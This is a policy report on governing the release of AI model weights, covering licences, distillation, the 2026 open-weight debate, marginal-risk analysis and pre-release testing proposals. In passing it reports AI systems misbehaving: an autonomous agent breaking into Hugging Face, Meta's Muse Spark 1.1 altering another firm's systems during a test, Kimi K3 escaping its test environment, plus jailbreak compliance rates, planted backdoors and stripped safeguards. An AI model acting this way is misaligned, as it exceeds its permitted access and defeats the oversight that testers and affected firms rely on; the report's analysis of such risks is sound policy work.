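# Governing the release of AI model weights: closed models, open models and the limits of government leverage

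## What model weights are and why releasing them changes who is in control

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with those numbers, a fairly short program and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let others use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to the model. Others publish the weights, after which people can copy, run and alter the model without asking the developer. A government can order a company that holds the only copy of a model to change it, restrict it or switch it off, but such an order does not affect copies that thousands of people have already downloaded. The US government has been considering what, if anything, to do about this since at least October 2023, when President Biden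 ordered the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights.

### Weights, fine-tuning, hosting and distillation

A language model uses arithmetic to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The software turns each token in the text into a list of numbers, then multiplies and adds these with other numbers called weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every token that could come next. Before training, the weights are random, and so are the predictions. During training, the software compares each prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the developer stops training and saves the weights as a file. Developers state a model's size in parameters, which in practice means the number of weights.

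Most of the expense of a large model is in producing its weights. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in a guide to the terms that a firm without the money to train such a model can still have one if somebody else publishes the weights.

Whoever holds a model's weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further, usually on a small set of examples for a new purpose such as legal drafting. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than the original training, but still a lot for a big model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, needs 3.25 terabytes of memory, about four times what it takes to run the model at its original precision. Less demanding methods leave the original weights alone and train a small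 set of additional numbers. Developers of closed models sometimes sell fine-tuning as a service and decide what they will allow, but when the weights are published, the person doing the training decides.

Hosting means running a model on a server so that people can use it. Users can host a model on their own machines, rent machines from a cloud company, or pay a host that runs the model and charges by the token. Small models can run on a personal computer, but in early 2025 Solaiman and colleagues estimated that the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B locally cost $200,000 or more.

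In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which passes on ability without copying any weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025, using answers from its large R1 model to train much smaller ones, some from Meta's Llama family. Because the method needs only outputs, a rival can also try it on a closed model by sending questions to the API, so keeping the weights secret only partly protects a model's abilities. According to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, officials in Washington worry that Chinese laboratories use distillation to turn expensive American closed models into cheap open ones.

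### The range of release

Between a model that never leaves the laboratory and one that anybody can rebuild from scratch there are several stopping places.

| Form of release | Who can run or use the model | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Models a laboratory has built but not offered to anyone |
| Selected customers | Customers who have passed an approval | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June 2026 |
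| Public app or API | Anyone with an account, on the developer's terms | Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | Anyone with the hardware, subject to conditions | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Meta's Muse Spark Open |
| Weights under a permissive licence | Anyone with the hardware, for nearly any purpose | DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss |
| Full open source | The same people, who also get the training data and code | Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia |

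People often say "open source" when they mean only that a model's weights are available. Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds open models and argues for them, reserves the term in the lecture *Open Language Models* for releases that also include the training data and code. Few releases meet the stricter published definitions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition, asks for. "Open-weight" is the safer term, though the maker of an open-weight model can still disclose very little about how it was made.

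Licences differ in the conditions they impose. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, both borrowed from ordinary software, let a user modify, sell and redistribute the model as long as the licence notice stays attached. Custom licences add conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), applies an extra condition to any company that sells access to models and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Such a company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open combines a revenue threshold, a branding requirement and an acceptable use policy. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) describes a more awkward problem, which is that these terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether a firm can safely train another model on them.

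### What a developer can do after release

When the weights stay on the developer's servers, every request goes through those servers. The developer can record what people ask and check the records for misuse. It can verify customers' identities, limit their use and close their accounts. It can fix a fault for every user overnight by replacing the model or tightening its filters. It can also withdraw the model entirely. Dawn reports that Anthropic took its two strongest models offline in June 2026 after a government order to block non-Americans from using them.

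Customers may see a developer's powers over a closed model as a nuisance or a threat. The developer can change the model without notice, read confidential prompts, and cut off access in an afternoon for reasons unrelated to the customer. A business that runs its own copy decides when the model changes, and nobody outside can read its prompts. Solaiman and colleagues count this stability and privacy as benefits of local hosting, but they also list as a risk that malicious users get the same benefits.

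Once the weights are published, the developer loses all four powers over every copy outside its own servers. A local copy sends no data back, so the developer cannot monitor its use, and the user has no account to close. The developer can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it. Deleting the download page does not affect copies already made. The weights also don't include the filters that run around the model. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) reports that when the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4, it warned that the protections on its API would not come with them and that anyone running the model would have to build their own. Any caution the developer trained into the weights does come with the file. For this reason, Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publication,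 although a downloader can try to train it away.

The developer keeps some influence after release. It still runs its own hosted version, chooses whether to publish the next model, and can sue over breaches of the licence. The right to sue has mattered little so far. Lambert notes that much of this licensing has never come before a court and that branding requirements have mostly been ineffective.

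### The chain from developer to user

Published weights seldom go straight from the laboratory to the person typing a question. A typical route is:

developer → model hub → modifier → host → application maker → user

The developer trains the model. A model hub stores the weights for download; the best known is Hugging Face. A modifier fine-tunes or otherwise alters the model, and may upload the result to the hub as a new model. A host runs the model on servers for paying customers. An application maker builds a product that uses the model, such as a coding assistant, and the user may not know which model it is. One company can fill several of these roles. DeepSeek, the developer of R1, was also a modifier when it retrained Llama models on R1's answers, and Amazon develops its own models as well as hosting models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

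A control point is any link where a government can enforce a rule against a party it can identify. The developer of a closed model is always one, but the other links matter more when a model's weights are open. A host has much the same powers over its customers as a closed model's developer. Databricks, an American data company that hosts Moonshot's Kimi models, has terms that let it cut off a customer at once on reasonable suspicion of a breach. How many people use a host depends on the model's size. Kimi K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes, nearly four times the memory that a compressed Llama 3.1 405B takes up, so few individuals will run K3 at home. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different hosts.

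Moonshot's licence for K3 requires most commercial hosts to have a contract with the Chinese company. Before K3, as the newsletter Interconnected explains, a host could download a Kimi model and sell its output without ever dealing with Moonshot. A firm that runs K3 only for its own purposes still doesn't need a contract.

The chain can also be very short. Someone with suitable hardware can download the file, change it and use it without involving anyone else after the download. Smaller models make this easy but are less capable. On the index Mozilla used in September 2026, the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scored twenty-three points below.

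### A short history to January 2025

The argument over release began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and declined to publish the largest version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. That version had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards. OpenAI released a small version first and larger ones over the following months while watching for misuse, then released the full model that November. This staged release allowed time for study because OpenAI kept the larger versions' weights private until it chose to publish them.

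In 2023 Meta lost control of the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models. In February it offered them to researchers who applied, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link to a copy on the message board 4chan, and the weights spread from there. Meta had tried to find a middle position between closed and open release by giving the weights only to approved people, but one recipient was enough to undo that. In July the company itself published the weights of the successor, Llama 2, and allowed most commercial uses.

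In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, under the MIT licence. Companies could install it on their own systems, and cloud providers could sell access to it without involving DeepSeek, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around that time. A Chinese company had given away a model close to the best that American firms were selling, and American rules on what American developers may publish would not have applied to it.

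### Open and closed models in late 2026

Chinese companies still dominate open-weight publishing. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax all publish weights, although Alibaba has also tried reserving its most advanced model for its cloud customers. Lambert reckoned that without two American releases in the same week of October, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one. The stronger of the two was Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. Mistral's Large 4 followed within weeks, and on 1 December Amazon launched Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. According to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026), Ergo comes with a free licence and an acceptable use policy.

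OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed, but a company can have both open and closed models. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, and Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models. Meta sells its most capable model, Muse Wonder, as a closed product. DeepSeek, which releases open models, said in December 2026 that it might withhold the weights of its most powerful future models if they failed further safety checks.

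Kimi K3 did more than any other release to sharpen the dispute in 2026. Moonshot launched it on its own service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, while the largest earlier Chinese models had 1.6 trillion, according to Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*. It uses only 104 billion of them for each token, which reduces the computation, but a host must still hold the whole file in memory. Moonshot conceded in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, though the margins vary by task. According to the model's information page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, it was roughly level with both on a test of work in a computer terminal (88.3, against 88.0 for Fable 5 and 88.8 for Sol) and well behind Fable 5 on a test of operating a desktop computer (58.3 against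 66.1). The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth in the world in July, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. By 1 September, four closed models led the firm's index, followed by four open ones.

Moonshot trained K3 further to make K3.1 Pro and released the new weights in November. News.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports Moonshot's figures for a newer version of the terminal test: 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

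The lag between closed and open models is roughly the warning a government gets between a dangerous ability appearing in a closed model and the same ability becoming free to download. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its general index. For finding and exploiting software flaws, where misuse is a more immediate worry, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months. The true lag may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions, as one would expect if some developers had trained their models with the public questions in mind. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its index to make such training harder, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*,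 so K3's July score is not directly comparable with newer ones.

There are three competing views of what governments should do. Under the first, developers could publish weights freely, and the law would target people who use models to do harm. Under the second, developers could publish the weights of every capable model only after it had passed stated tests. Under the third, governments would ban some weights outright, because of what the model can do or because it comes from China. The choice depends on how much governments have actually obtained from the developers of closed models, and on whether export law, AI law and the First Amendment let the United States restrict publication at all. It also depends on whether safeguards survive fine-tuning, whether any rule can reach a small firm or a single person with a copy, and how much one country's rule achieves while developers elsewhere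 keep publishing.

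## The case for open release with the law aimed at harmful use

The fullest recent statement of the case for open release is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July and signed by well over 200 companies. The US government was then considering tighter controls on advanced AI, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 three days later. Two days before the letter, the Little Tech Association, a group of more than 200 startups, wrote to the White House science adviser and the commerce secretary to oppose an outright ban, according to The Indian Express's *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. The startups argued that losing access to foreign models would weaken them and give the largest AI companies a monopoly.

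### The argument of the July 2026 letter

The signatories begin with the history of software. In the 1980s, when most companies kept their code private, some programmers began publishing theirs for anyone to study and change. Code published this way now supports most of the internet, and the signatories want open weights to provide a similar shared base for AI.

Much of their case is about cost. A startup or a university can use published models for most of its work and save the expensive closed ones for the few problems that need them. American companies already do this on a large scale. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November report from the House homeland security committee's Republicans and the House select committee on China. According to that report, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API. In August,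 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. People who use OpenRouter are shopping around, so the share across American business is probably lower, though OpenRouter's records leave out firms that run models on their own machines.

Open weights also let companies compete to sell the same model. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a paper from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, explains that hosts from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI can all offer the same published model, and that this competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. With a closed model, the developer decides who may sell it. The signatories expect open weights to bring the same competition to chips and applications.

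The signatories also want customers to have control and avoid being locked into one supplier. Airbnb told the congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility". Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

The first part of the signatories' safety argument is that outsiders can examine a published model, find its weaknesses and develop protections. Researchers do value this access. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing the Chinese models would be a big problem for research. But the comparison with open-source software is weaker here than the signatories suggest, because nobody can yet read weights line by line as a programmer reads source code. The Manhattan Institute,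 which favours open release, accepts that checking a model for hidden malicious instructions is difficult and perhaps impossible. It cites research by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, in which 250 doctored training documents were enough to plant a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Publishing weights lets more people look for faults, but they can easily miss one that somebody hid on purpose.

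The other part concerns dependence on a few closed providers. Intruders can breach a closed model, customers can misuse it, and it can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If most of the economy relies on three or four such models, each is a single point of failure. Customers saw something like this in June, when Anthropic took its two strongest models offline after a government order. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought it reasonable for the signatories to worry that officials might next restrict open weights on safety grounds.

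The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose a ban because attackers already use advanced AI, and defenders need models of similar ability to find and fix weaknesses first. They ask for protections against "real and demonstrated harms", computing power for startups and researchers, and public investment in shared datasets and testing tools. They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique and want narrower legal remedies against companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models. Waiting until a harm has been "demonstrated" is reasonable for fraud or a stolen password, but it would mean letting a very large harm happen once before the law responds.

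### Who signed and what they stand to gain

The letter had 25 signatories when it was published, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, IBM, Palantir and Hugging Face. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing, and Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that these three would gain most from a crackdown on open weights. By 2 August, Willison counted 235 signatories, including OpenAI and Amazon. Google and SpaceX are also on the list Microsoft later published. Anthropic is not on that list, and it set out its own position three days after the letter.

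OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed, gave up little by signing the letter, because it doesn't commit signatories to publish anything. Axios describes OpenAI and Anthropic as aligned in warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company sees open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework. OpenAI has not described that framework in detail.

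Many of the other signatories make money when open models spread. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who wants to run these models. Together AI, Fireworks AI and Databricks charge customers for using models that other companies trained. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups that would otherwise pay a closed provider for every token. DoorDash, the delivery company, was one of the three firms that the congressional investigators studied for their use of Chinese open-weight models.

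Their opponents have interests too. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is among the critics who see a risk of regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting established companies. According to Axios, these critics fear that safety rules would entrench the largest firms by making it harder for competitors to release models. This could happen even if everyone who wrote the rules meant well. Safety tests cost roughly the same whether a developer has fifty employees or five thousand, so they are a much greater burden on the smaller company. This criticism is relevant to how rules are designed and who should pay for them, but neither side's financial interests can settle whether a given model is dangerous.

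### The marginal-risk test

Supporters of open release often say that critics blame open models for things people could do anyway. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this complaint into a test. They ask about marginal risk, which is the risk that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models, existing software and the web. A model that explains how to pick a lock has a marginal risk near zero, because a search engine will find the same instructions. The test has six steps:

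1. Specify the threat: who would misuse the model, how, and against whom.
2. Estimate how much of this harm would occur without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open weights add, given those tools and defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to published work on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little research to say how large the marginal risk was. They thought much of the disagreement arose because different studies had covered different steps.

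The search for software flaws is a useful example because there is now more evidence about it. Suppose a criminal gang wants to find an unknown flaw in widely used business software and write a program that exploits it. Even without open models, the gang can use fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until it crashes, or buy an exploit from a specialist. It can also open accounts with a closed model under false names and try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round the model's safeguards. Keeping weights closed does not rule out attacks. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the Manhattan Institute notes that investigators later traced the intrusion to agents from OpenAI.

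Existing defences include patches, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and the refusals and account closures of closed-model developers. Open weights remove the refusals and account closures, so their marginal risk depends on how well closed providers keep criminals out. The Manhattan Institute has collected some relevant figures. The UK AI Security Institute puts the best open Chinese models four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. An open release therefore seldom creates a new ability, but it does remove the provider who might have refused. In 2025 tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when common jailbreaks were used, compared with 8% for the American models tested. A gang gains a good deal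 from a capable open model if closed providers still refuse that reliably, but it gains mainly convenience and privacy if it can get round them with a little effort.

Defenders can use open models too. A software company can run the same open model on its own code, fix what it finds and send the patch to every customer. When Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion, the safeguards on the leading closed models blocked its team's requests for help in analysing the attack, so the team used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own servers. But many organisations install patches late or never. On this evidence, the marginal risk is real but mostly temporary, and it is greatest between a model's release and the day potential victims update their software. This conclusion assumes that closed models stay ahead and that defenders use the open ones, and either assumption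 could fail.

The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline includes every open model already in circulation, each new release looks like a small step, even when ten such steps add up to something nobody would have approved all at once. Anyone who applies the test to successive releases should also compare each one with an earlier, fixed baseline.

### The 2024 federal recommendation

The US government reached a similar position in the report that President Biden ordered in October 2023. In it, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, considered three options for "dual-use foundation models", its term for large general-purpose models that could threaten security.

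NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* listed several possible restrictions, including bans, export controls, staged release, and government approval of licences before publication. Officials thought restrictions might make biological weapons harder to develop and slow rival countries, but would also hold back safety research and might drive investment and talent abroad. The risks would remain if other countries kept publishing. They also noted that a rule aimed at large models would miss some serious abuse, because people were already making sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, with open-weight image models well below the report's threshold of 10 billion parameters.

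The opposite course was to leave openness alone or promote it with subsidies and government purchasing. This would burden developers least, but officials feared it would leave the government unable to see new dangers coming. Monitoring was a middle course in which the government would test open and closed models, gather evidence from developers and auditors, and build the capacity to act. This would cost public money, and the duty to supply information could burden small companies.

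On 30 July 2024, the NTIA chose monitoring and advised against immediate restrictions on the weights of even the largest models (NTIA, 2024). It was judging the models of mid-2024, six months before DeepSeek's R1 and two years before Kimi K3, and its advice supports open release only for as long as monitoring finds no reason to restrict it. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek are the kind of monitoring the agency had in mind. Acting on the results is harder, because a government cannot recall published weights. It can warn likely victims and help them strengthen their defences, or restrict the next release.

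### Rules for systems and uses

When NTIA asked for comments, GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, argued in *Helping policymakers weigh the benefits of open source AI* that governments should regulate complete AI systems and the ways people use them, rather than model weights, because the model is only one component. The software around a model can extend what it does, for example by connecting it to other programs, or limit it with filters. GitHub expected restrictions on models to hinder useful work more than they prevented crime.

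Two companies might download the same weights, one to build a tool that summarises meetings and the other to build one that ranks job applicants. Under GitHub's approach, the company ranking applicants would have to meet the rules for high-risk systems, perhaps by testing for discrimination. The company summarising meetings would have few duties, and the developer who published the weights would have none for either product. A rule on the weights themselves would have to treat both companies alike or rest on a guess about what people would build.

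This works well for companies that the authorities can find and that have a reputation to lose. Criminals will not register their systems, so GitHub wants governments to plan for abuse and strengthen society's defences. Fraud and computer intrusion are already crimes whatever tools the offender uses, but the police still have to find the offender, and someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with the developer. Society can absorb some unsolved frauds, but the approach is much less useful against a harm so large that punishing the culprit afterwards would do little good.

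### Proposals for more American releases

Some supporters of open release want the government to do more than leave publishers alone. They worry that American companies publish too little and that developers elsewhere are filling the gap. The Manhattan Institute cites figures showing that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American ones for 36.5%. Chinese developers also attach fewer conditions. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of the Chinese models had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, against 29% of the American ones. Uren concludes from the November congressional report that American firms will keep choosing Chinese models until they have a good domestic alternative.

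The leading laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models, without risking a lawsuit. The Manhattan Institute proposes requiring any laboratory that uses this protection to publish the weights of capable models on a predictable schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. Regular releases would let other companies plan products around American models, which they cannot do when releases are occasional and at the laboratory's discretion.

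The terms would be hard to set. A model has to be good enough to draw users away from Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so close to a laboratory's best product that it gives away the company's advantage. The institute admits that this range is narrow. It has probably narrowed further as Chinese models have approached the closed frontier, since a release now has to be stronger to attract users. A laboratory could also decline the safe harbour and publish nothing, so the scheme works only if laboratories value the legal protection more than secrecy. Their fear of distillation makes them want the protection, but it also makes them reluctant to publish even their older models.

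Congress is considering a more modest bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, listed as H.R. 10152 in House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade* (2026). The subcommittee passed it on 1 September 2026, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), from Evans's office. It then needed to pass the full committee and both houses, and it lapses unless it does so before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

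According to the sponsor's summary, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to find out what discourages people from using American open models and develop policies to address those obstacles. The department would also assess the leading models from "foreign adversary" countries for censorship, accuracy, and risks to data, supply chains and national security, including chemical and biological threats. It would publish the findings alongside figures on the cost, performance and adoption of American open models. The summary mentions no licence, test or ban for publishers of weights. The bill would in effect continue the monitoring that NTIA recommended and do some promotion of American open models.

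### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

The case for open release depends on new models helping defenders at least as much as attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warns against assuming this. AI researchers borrowed the idea from computer security, where publishing a flaw often helps defenders more, but the paper argues that AI research might work differently.

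Defences take much longer to deploy in biology than in software. When someone finds a flaw in a program, the maker can write a patch in days and send it to every user at almost no cost. To protect people from a new pathogen, scientists would have to develop a vaccine or a drug, test it on volunteers, manufacture it and get it to billions of people. A model might shorten the laboratory work, but it would do much less to speed up trials and manufacturing. If the same model saved an attacker and a vaccine team six months each, the attacker could still finish long before the vaccine arrived.

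Defenders also need open weights less than attackers do. Vaccine makers and public health laboratories are known institutions, so a closed developer can check who they are and give them a version with fewer restrictions. A person planning an attack would fail the same check. In biology, publishing the weights may therefore add little for defenders, who could have had access anyway, and a great deal for the few people whom every provider would turn away. NTIA acknowledged in 2024 that without restrictions even amateurs could use a model that created new biological threats.

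Supporters of open release reply that knowledge is only part of what an attacker needs. Growing and spreading a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and much of the written knowledge is already in libraries. Governments can regulate the physical steps, for instance by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, and such a rule works whichever model the attacker used. Supporters also doubt that developers of closed models will serve defenders well. The closed models refused to help Hugging Face during an emergency, even though it was a well-known company.

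The last point applies most to software, where a defender may need help within hours. Vaccine research is slower, which leaves time to check credentials, and closed developers could fix the problem by approving defenders in advance. The argument about materials and skills is stronger, but it needs measurements. In 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that no study had yet measured how much a model trained on, for example, the virology literature would help someone develop a biological weapon. Supporters could fairly say that nobody had shown a marginal risk, and critics could fairly object to the lack of studies. A danger this large has to be measured before the weights are released, and the Manhattan Institute already makes an independent evaluation a condition of the releases it wants.

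## The case for testing every capable model before its weights are released

A release gate is a rule that a developer may publish a model's weights only after the model has passed stated tests. Supporters think a developer's duties should depend on what its model can do, whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights. A small model that summarises documents would be exempt. A model that might help someone break into a power company's network would be tested first, and the results would determine whether the developer could publish the weights, offer the model only through an API, or do neither.

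### Amodei's statement of 27 July 2026

When Anthropic did not sign the July open letter, critics including David Sacks accused it of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote in a published reply that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good.

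Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it to gain military superiority or repress its own people. Open weights have little to do with this, since the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security ministry. Amodei also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models themselves may have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may well be riskier than closed ones in both respects. But he sees no benefit in stopping American businesses from using open models, because such attacks are unlikely to come from legitimate American businesses.

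Instead of a ban, Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling. China makes few advanced chips, so he expects its developers to stay behind without American ones. These controls would also slow the training of models that American law cannot reach. Distillation weakens the controls because it takes much less computing than training from scratch. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it. He therefore wants action against companies that distil on an industrial scale, whether or not they publish weights.

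Amodei's plan would require developers of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to test them for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He expects the tests to show whether open models are more dangerous, and does not ask anyone to assume that they are. He says testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to some of it because biological weapons threaten China too. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, had called for mandatory testing of cutting-edge models a week earlier.

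Amodei does not define "sufficiently capable" or say which test results should stop a release. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* calls the statement ambiguous for this reason. Amodei praises only open models without dangerous capabilities, and the AI industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If a model had to lack such abilities to pass, every leading open model would soon fail, and the testing rule would amount to a ban on them. Supporters of testing could answer that a test ought to stop dangerous models. But people who support mandatory testing can still disagree about nearly every release, so the pass mark matters at least as much as the principle of testing.

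### Whether open models should be exempt from review

In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models, apparently excluding open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects to the exemption, using Meta as an example. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's internal systems during a cybersecurity test, after a configuration error by the testing company, Irregular, let it reach the internet. At the time, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy saw no reason for that plan to exempt version 1.2 from the tests a closed version would face. Researchers also found that Kimi K3, an open model, had escaped its test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems.

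MacCarthy rejects the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because criminals will use a version with the safeguards removed. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered, though MacCarthy does not say whether the answer would have worked. But MacCarthy argues that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning them, or get round them by distillation, and nobody concludes that closed models need no safeguards.

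The comparison is only partly fair, because the developer of a closed model can supervise fine-tuning, while nobody supervises it on a downloaded copy. If anyone can remove the safeguards, a better answer is for testers to remove them first and measure what the model can do without them. MacCarthy would also ban models that fail the review and thinks governments could enforce the ban.

### Tiered and staged release

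Testing a model before release can lead to decisions other than publishing or withholding its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes several levels of access, with more openness for models whose developers have shown them to be safer. The paper was a response to inconsistent decisions by developers. Anthropic had judged that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 then scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, and DeepSeek published the weights with minimal constraints. General benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the scores don't prove that R1 was as dangerous. But Anthropic had not disclosed its tests and thresholds, so outsiders could not determine whether R1 was.

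Under the proposal, developers could still publish the weights of most models. If a model crossed a danger threshold but was still valuable to science, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data with approved researchers. Other users could work in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can run and study the model without downloading it. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

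Restricted downloads can leak, as LLaMA's weights did in 2023. A sandbox avoids this because the weights never leave the host's servers, but somebody has to pay for the computers and for the staff who check applicants.

Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to set the thresholds with help from specialists in fields such as biology. They think formal international standards would take too long. One method they recommend is the safety case, in which a developer makes precise claims about a model's safety and supports each with evidence. This would give outsiders much more to dispute than a bare announcement that the model passed.

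Thinking Machines, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, applies a similar idea over time. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company asks whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, for example because organisations have had time to fix their software. The company might first offer a model through a monitored API, then allow fine-tuning on its own servers or give access to vetted defenders, and publish the weights only when the evidence supports it. A model that is too risky today could become safe enough to publish as defences improve. This approach suits software flaws better than biological risks, because a vaccine could take longer to arrive than the model remains commercially useful.

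Before publishing its Inkling models, Thinking Machines tested what they knew about weapons and hacking and whether they could put that knowledge to use in realistic settings. It also paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and sound. Four outside organisations then tested Inkling for the company:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide.
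- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

The company fine-tuned the models to find out how dangerous they could become. It concluded that releasing their weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

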